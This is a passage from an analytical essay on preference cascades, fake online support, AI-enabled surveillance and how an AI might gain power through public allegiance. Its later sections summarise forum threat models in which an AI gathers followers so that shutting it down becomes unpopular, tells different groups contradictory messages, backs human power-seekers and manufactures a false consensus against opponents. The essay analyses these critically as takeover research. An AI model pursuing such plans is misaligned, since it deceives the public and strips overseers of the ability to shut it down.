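| 14 | 2.3% | 24.7% |
| 19 | 0.6% | 34.4% |
| 24 | 0.1% | 64.0% |

If the fakes are exposed after three weeks, real support is still below the tipping point and shrinks back. If they are exposed a week later, real support has passed 20% and continues to grow, because there are now enough real supporters to attract others. But it gains only about four points over the next ten weeks, so an observer could easily think that exposing the fakes had worked.

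False support has no lasting effect where only one equilibrium exists. In the first version of Kuran's country, sustaining the rumour of 70% support could keep a fifth of the people in the opposition, but they would leave once the rumour stopped. The deception therefore has a lasting effect only if there is already enough hidden support, or indifference, for a real majority to form.

Governments can use the same method. If 22% of the country really supports the opposition, the movement is above its tipping point. A government that added artificial loyalists equal to a fifth of the population would reduce the opposition's visible share to 22 out of 120, or about 18%. If people believed what they saw, the movement would shrink.

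The example assumes that people learn about the opposition only online. A protest would test the claim of 25% support, because artificial accounts can't fill a square or protect anyone from arrest. If only a tenth of the expected crowd arrived, people would probably see through the deception before real support reached the tipping point. The deception is likely to last longer where people can't gather safely or where the public act itself takes place online.

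### When people expect fakes

Once people know that much of the support they see online could be artificial, they will discount it, as citizens discount propaganda in models of regime change. This is the main reason easily made fakes may not make cascades more common.

The discount also applies to real supporters. Suppose that people assume a share d of the visible support for a movement is fake when all of it is genuine. They then expect only (1 − d)S. Putting this into the rule above and solving for the level at which support just sustains itself gives a new tipping point of

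0.2/(1 − 2d).

If people discount visible support by 10%, the tipping point rises from 20% to 25%. A 20% discount raises it to 33%, and a 40% discount raises it to 100%. With any larger discount, even unanimous support would shrink. A genuine movement with 30% support would therefore succeed in a trusting population but fail in one that suspected a fifth of that support was artificial.

A government that wanted to prevent cascades might benefit more from general suspicion than from deceiving people successfully. Schroeder and colleagues warn that some bot operators may welcome exposure because it makes people doubt everyone else, and that opponents can discredit real people by calling them bots. They also expect some readers to turn to verified news outlets or smaller private groups. Private groups may help people trust each other, but a message shared within one does less to create common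 knowledge across a country.

It is less clear how much people discount expressions of support that may be fake. In their 2026 study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive. But an argument can convince a reader regardless of who wrote it, so this result may not apply to expressions of support, which are evidence of public opinion only if they come from real people.

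In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents repeatedly describe the same abstract shape to random partners. People at first resisted copying partners they thought were AI, but became more willing as the agents' wording came close to the group's norm. When agents made up an eighth of the group, agreement was 8% stronger than among people alone. When they made up a third, it was 23% weaker, because neither side fully adapted to the other. When they made up three quarters, agreement was strong again, but around the agents' descriptions. Nobody had reason to defend a particular description, so the game is weak evidence about political allegiance. Still, a moderate number of AI agents could break up agreement without replacing it with one of their own.

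### Making it easier to act

AI could also make it easier for people to act together. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that openly disclosed AI tools could help people who lack the time or language skills to take part in politics. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap and capable persuasion might also help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer rivals. There is much less evidence for these benefits than for AI's ability to persuade. In Kuran's terms, such help would lower thresholds, but help such as translation would do little for people who stay at home because they fear prison.

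People may also let AI agents make choices for them. Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, gave five language models the same choices that human participants had made about energy policies and messaging apps. The models needed to see fewer adopters than the humans did before adopting something themselves. In simulated networks, replacing 20% of the people with agents based on GPT-3.5 multiplied support for an energy policy by 1.14 and adoption of an app by 2.22. The agents joined early, which gave the humans around them more adopters to follow without any attempt to deceive them. The simulations assumed that people give an agent's choice as much weight as a person's.

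### Surveillance and censorship

Governments can use AI to keep open dissent risky. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the money and labour that mass surveillance requires. East Germany needed many officers and informants to watch its citizens, and software can now do some of that work.

Surveillance can also weaken the feedback that drives a cascade. In Granovetter's riots, a bigger crowd is safer. Suppose, for illustration, that the police can hold 500 people. A person then faces a 50% risk of arrest in a crowd of 1,000 and a 1% risk in a crowd of 50,000. If cameras also let the police identify and punish a tenth of any crowd later, the risk in the larger crowd rises to about 10%, so its size offers much less protection than before. A government could hardly punish a tenth of a crowd of millions, and it can't use its records if it falls. Surveillance should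 therefore do most to prevent a cascade while the movement is small.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that this happens. It found that local unrest in China led the authorities to buy more facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The data covered 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. An area that buys cameras may also tighten censorship or hire more police, so some of the fall in unrest could have other causes or reflect fewer reports.

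*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models how individuals respond when an authority chooses how severely to punish dissent. Each person in the model has a level of boldness. If surveillance is perfect, anyone whose boldness at least equals the severity of punishment says exactly what they want, and everyone else keeps quiet enough to avoid punishment. How strongly people disagree no longer affects which group they belong to. Small, deniable complaints, which are one way cautious people find out that others share their views, also disappear. As a mild real example, the paper cites the immediate drop in visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects after the 2013 revelations about American online surveillance.

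Censorship affects what people expect others to do, as well as the risks of acting, because it hides other people's willingness to act. *The party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian research institute ASPI, describes how the Chinese Communist Party uses language models to automate censorship, extend surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. The report relies partly on procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements, which are better evidence of what the authorities are building than of how well it works. Law (2026) says in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship* that Chinese censorship now covers both public and private domains.

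More selective censorship could avoid the backlash that Nepal's ban on social media provoked. If software removed only the messages that revealed support for a march, most people would not know anything was missing. As with hidden repression, the country might look calm and lightly governed.

AI that strengthens a government could make cascades rarer, even if other uses of AI make them easier to start. It may also make the cascades that still happen harder to predict, because private opinion can keep changing while fewer people express it.

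### Finding hidden discontent

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, some of them about politics, and they may tell a chatbot things they would never tell a pollster. Anyone who could analyse these conversations would have a much larger sample than any survey, and could follow changes from day to day.

A large sample does not stop people from hiding their views, which is the problem list experiments try to solve. People will also hide their views in conversations that they suspect a government can read. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* links this to the dictator's dilemma, in which repression distorts the information that reaches the ruler. Public posts are even less reliable. Donati and Song note that a small and possibly unrepresentative minority writes most comments, and that few readers reply to them.

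Software would also have to infer opinions from indirect signs, and its errors matter. Suppose it flags 30% of a population as discontented. If it correctly flags 80% of people who are discontented and wrongly flags 10% of those who are not, the true share p satisfies

0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.3,

so about 29% are discontented. If it wrongly flags 20% of contented people instead, the same result means that only 17% are. More data would not show which figure is right. Researchers would need to check the software against people whose private views they already knew, and frightened people are the hardest to include in such a check. A later secret ballot would be a good test, but the governments most exposed to preference cascades seldom hold honest ones.

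Simulating citizens with language models seems less promising still. Feng and colleagues found that the models responded more strongly to other people's choices than humans did, even when the models were given the participants' demographic details. They warn that forecasts based on these models may exaggerate how far a behaviour will spread.

AI may still measure opinion better than pollsters in some places, particularly where people speak fairly freely but seldom answer surveys. It could detect changes sooner, as the secret youth surveys did in East Germany, and governments could respond with concessions or arrests. But AI would have the same limit as better surveys, because people often don't know their own thresholds until they see the first people around them stop displaying support.

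## How fast an AI could gain power through public allegiance

Writers who fear that AI systems could gain power over people disagree about whether there would be a decisive moment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that there might never be one. In its account, governments and markets serve people fairly well partly because states need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI systems did most of the work, people could still vote and shop, but officials and managers would have less reason to respond to them.

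This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Companies and ministries automate because their rivals do and they would fall behind if they didn't. Attempts to fix one problem can also make another worse. If a government supported everyone who had lost a job to AI, citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on their taxes.

This process doesn't need a preference cascade, since nobody has to change sides in public, but it could still speed up suddenly. A company might keep its staff while most of its rivals do, but automate once half of them have. AI adoption could therefore jump, as participation does in Granovetter's riot example, even if the technology improved steadily. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a related possibility, in which small harms from AI accumulate until they pass critical thresholds.

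Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have gone on strike over AI. Jedlička expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost jobs or autonomy to it. The mere expectation of very powerful AI could also cause a sudden break in society, much as a rumour can cause a bank run. The argument rests on historical analogies, and Jedlička accepts that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect, but it does show why politics could change suddenly even if the technology improves steadily.

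### Support first, power later

An older worry was that people would use persuasive software on each other. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) expected this software to improve slowly while defences against it also improved, so public reasoning would get worse, but not drastically. He still thought this mattered, because a society that reasons badly could miss its last chance to prevent an AI takeover, possibly long before the takeover itself. The chatbot experiments of 2025 and 2026 fit this forecast better than the fear that AI would drive everyone insane.

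*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an essay from an online forum, describes an AI that runs in one large data centre and can't move elsewhere without losing much of its ability. If it tried to build a drone factory, people would notice and could switch it off. It therefore plans to gather human supporters first, until shutting it down would be very unpopular, and to pursue its goals more freely only after that.

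The imagined AI offers a quasi-religious message to its most devoted followers and promises economic renewal to more practical people. It tells the powerful that they can't win and might as well join. This last message could work without changing anyone's private preferences, because it changes expectations, as Khomeini's demonstrations did. But the plan would be at risk if the devoted followers found out what the AI was telling the powerful.

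According to the essay, the scenario is very uncertain and depends on two conditions. AI would have to spend a long time able to persuade large numbers of people but unable to seize infrastructure directly or rapidly improve itself. One system would also have to be far ahead of the others, which doesn't fit well with a market where several companies sell rival chatbots.

According to the essay, perhaps 25% to 30% of the public readily take up fanatical new beliefs, but this estimate is based only on a general impression of history. It is close to the 25% in the naming game by coincidence, because that figure was for a committed minority, and people who convert easily may also leave easily.

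### The sceptics' case and the reply

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another forum essay, begins with a friend's objection that there is something like an efficient market for power. Many ambitious people are looking for ways to gain influence, so any easy way has probably been used already. Societies also adapt to new tricks, unlike a computer with a security flaw, which stays open to attack until someone repairs it.

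Simon adds in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that deeply held political views are hard to change and that persuasive messages have to compete for scarce attention. People already discount what they hear from politicians and news outlets they distrust, and will probably treat AI the same way. If every party and company has a persuasive AI, their efforts may largely cancel out, although the owners of the best systems could still gain an advantage.

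Sceptics also note that human experts who advise governments have not usually taken over, even though they often exaggerate the threats in their own field or favour one party. This comparison is reassuring only while leaders can check the advice. An AI system that summarised a minister's documents, drafted her replies and advised her colleagues would control much more of what she knew than any one human adviser does.

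The essay answers the efficient-market objection by arguing that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon Bonaparte did gain power, so a sufficiently capable AI could help a human ally do the same. Most people with such ambitions fail, but an AI could support many of them and concentrate on those who made progress. For illustration, if each attempt had a 2% chance of success, 50 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of producing at least one ruler. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because if one were exposed, everyone would be on guard against the rest.

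The historical examples support a narrower claim than the essay makes. Persuasion gave Hitler, the Bolsheviks and Bonaparte committed followers, but they also needed armed force or the help of insiders to take power. The Nazis won at most 37% of the vote in a free national election, and Hitler became chancellor because President Paul von Hindenburg appointed him. The Bolsheviks won about a quarter of the vote in late 1917, in an election held after they had seized the capital. Bonaparte took power in a coup that soldiers completed.

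The essay suggests that an AI might start by winning over the head of an AI company. That would not require public allegiance, so polls could not give any warning of it.

### Is there hidden support for AI?

An AI that openly sought support in the United States would start with little. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys from 2026, all based on random samples of adults, and found more negative than positive views of AI in each.

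| What the survey asked about AI | Month in 2026 | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it does more harm or more good | March | 55% | 34% |
| The same, with a middle answer available | May | nearly 40% | 9% |
| Whether its growing use in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited | June | 52% | 9% |
| Its effect on the country over the next decade | June and July | 42% | 17% |
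| Whether it is bad or good for society | October | 57% | 42% |

The wording matters, since far fewer people give a positive answer when they can choose a neutral one. The trend also depends on the survey. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has barely changed since. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes improved for two years and then worsened, especially among young adults. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that 31% saw more harm than good in the Gallup survey a year earlier.

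The jump in 2023 came soon after the release of ChatGPT. Respondents gave their answers to pollsters, not in front of their neighbours, so their private opinions had probably changed as many people reacted separately to the same event. Private preferences can therefore sometimes change quickly without a cascade.

Americans face little punishment for praising AI, and four of the five surveys used online panels, where respondents answer without an interviewer. Some people may still be embarrassed to tell a pollster that they like AI. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 50% think AI is good for them personally and 42% think it is good for society. That gap looks more like people enjoying a product while worrying about its wider effects than like people hiding their views.

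Using AI is not a sign of allegiance to it. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup found people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. Even people who are excited about AI may not want an AI system to hold power.

Kuran's model shows how much difference this makes. In the earlier numerical illustration, a person with private preference x joins a side once its expected share of support reaches

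(1.25 − x)/1.5.

Suppose people's private support for a pro-AI movement is scored so that 1 is complete support. Suppose also that the 9% in Pew's survey who are more excited than concerned score 0.9, the 37% who are equally concerned and excited score 0.5, and the 52% who are more concerned score 0.1. These scores, which are arbitrary, give the three groups thresholds of 23%, 50% and 77%, respectively.

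If everyone expected the pro-AI movement to have 60% support, only 46% would join. Expectations would then fall, and the movement would shrink to nothing. It would grow by itself only if people expected it to have at least 77% support. For a movement against AI, the preferences are reversed and the tipping point is about 23%. The concerned 52% would join first, and the others would join because so many already had.

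On these assumptions, an AI would have to persuade most of its open supporters rather than bring out support they already held in private. The first stage of the two-stage plan would then go only as fast as the AI could change people's minds, and pollsters would have a good chance of detecting it.

Polls about AI would be much less useful if the AI worked through a human leader or movement. The hidden sympathisers would then be people who privately agreed with that movement about, say, immigration or corruption, and they might dislike AI. American polls are also weak evidence about opinion in countries where people fear AI less.

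### A cascade against AI

Opposition to AI has far more potential support. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, as do majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. About two thirds oppose building new data centres, according to ABC's poll. In a September 2026 survey that Roser cites, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

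Most of this opposition is visible, as discontent was in Nepal. But people can't tell from a poll how many others would join a boycott or a strike, or change their vote because of AI. A public event that revealed this could make people switch sides quickly, particularly politicians and managers who had supported AI because they thought everyone else did. An AI could try to prevent that without making itself popular, by keeping its opponents from expecting each other to act, for example with a synthetic consensus.

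Such a movement might also stall if opposing AI became a mark of party loyalty, because it could then attract most of one party but few people from the other. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

A backlash would not necessarily make takeover harder. Simon thinks the more serious danger is that governments and the media will slowly erode trust in themselves by using AI carelessly, even if AI hardly affects elections. People who distrust their institutions may be less willing to defend them against a movement that an AI supports.

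### Three clocks

How much warning people would have depends on three processes that run at different speeds: preparing private opinion, getting people to change sides publicly, and gaining lasting control. Lasting control takes more than a victory. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence with no realistic way of ever restoring it. A government that can still lose the next election, or that the army can remove, does not have that kind of control.

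| Clock | Human examples | What AI could shorten | What could still cause delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing opinion | About four years among young East Germans | Persuasion, by talking to millions of people at once | Reaching people who don't want to listen; opinions that fade |
| Public change of sides | About six weeks in East Germany; two days in Nepal | Finding out what others think; agreeing when to act | Fear of punishment; doubts about whether support is real |
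| Gaining lasting control | 18 months for Hitler after his appointment; years of civil war for the Bolsheviks | Surveillance and administration; replacing disloyal staff | Elections, courts, armies, rival states and the time needed to build machines |

AI could probably speed up shifts in private opinion most where people already talk to chatbots often and have weak opinions. Where opposition to a government is already widespread, nearly all of that shift may have happened before any AI gets involved.

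Once a cascade takes off, it already moves quickly without AI, so AI can't save much time at that stage. It could save much more in the slow period that can come before a sudden jump in support, because a modest increase in the number of people willing to join would shorten that period considerably.

Institutions have the most influence over how long it takes to turn public support into formal power. If a country votes every four years and support for an AI-backed party jumps at a random time, the average wait for the next election is two years. During that time, opponents can investigate the party, courts can enforce limits on it, and some new supporters may change their minds. This protection depends on officials following the rules. If they expect the party to win, some may defect by obeying it before the election.

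In the gradual view, people lose control to AI while public allegiance barely changes, so steady opinion polls wouldn't show that people were still in control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small reductions in human control over military systems might go undetected until people had already given up their authority. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking signs of lost control directly, such as the share of major company decisions that AI systems make and how far legislation has become too complex for people to understand.

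### When machines replace soldiers and officials

Public allegiance has mattered to rulers largely because soldiers, police and officials come from the public. Kulveit and colleagues write that a government therefore can't do too much harm to the families and communities its forces come from, and that individual soldiers can refuse orders. Automated forces would weaken both limits. Governments that lived on taxes from AI companies would also need less from their citizens, much as some oil-rich states do now.

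The model of protesters and officers by Tyson and Smith can show the effect. Suppose that machines which always obey the government replace a share m of its human supporters, and that each machine is as useful as the person it replaces. The regime then survives if

θ + λ(m + (1 − m)E) > R,

and the tipping point becomes

θ\* = 1 − cᵣ − λ(1 − (1 − m)cₐ).

In the earlier example with cᵣ at 0.4, λ at 0.5 and cₐ at 0.6, θ\* was 0.4 and a regime with a strength of 0.3 fell. If machines replace half of the government's supporters, θ\* drops to 0.25 and the same regime survives. Replacing slightly more than a third would have been enough to save it. With complete automation, θ\* is 0.1, so protest could bring down only a very weak regime.

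The result reverses if the machines stop obeying the government. With half of the supporters replaced and every machine refusing orders, θ\* rises to 0.5, and regimes that would have survived with human forces can fall. Unlike human officers, machines running the same software could all stop obeying at once, without waiting for others to desert first and without early deserters to warn the government. A misaligned AI that controlled those machines would need much less public support than a movement that had to win over an army.

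Complete automation is a strong assumption, because people would still have to supply, repair and program the machines for some time. A small group of technicians could become as important as the officers they replaced, and a few of them could then decide the outcome.

A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asks what a persuasive AI could do with power if it still needed people to run everything. Another commenter answers that the AI would convince everyone it was safe, speed up the deployment of robots that could replace people, and then take over. On that path, the AI needs public allegiance, or at least acquiescence, only while voters, workers and officials can still stop the robots from being built. A cascade against AI would also be most effective during that period. If people changed sides only after the machines could maintain and defend themselves, even near-unanimous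 opposition might not restore human control.
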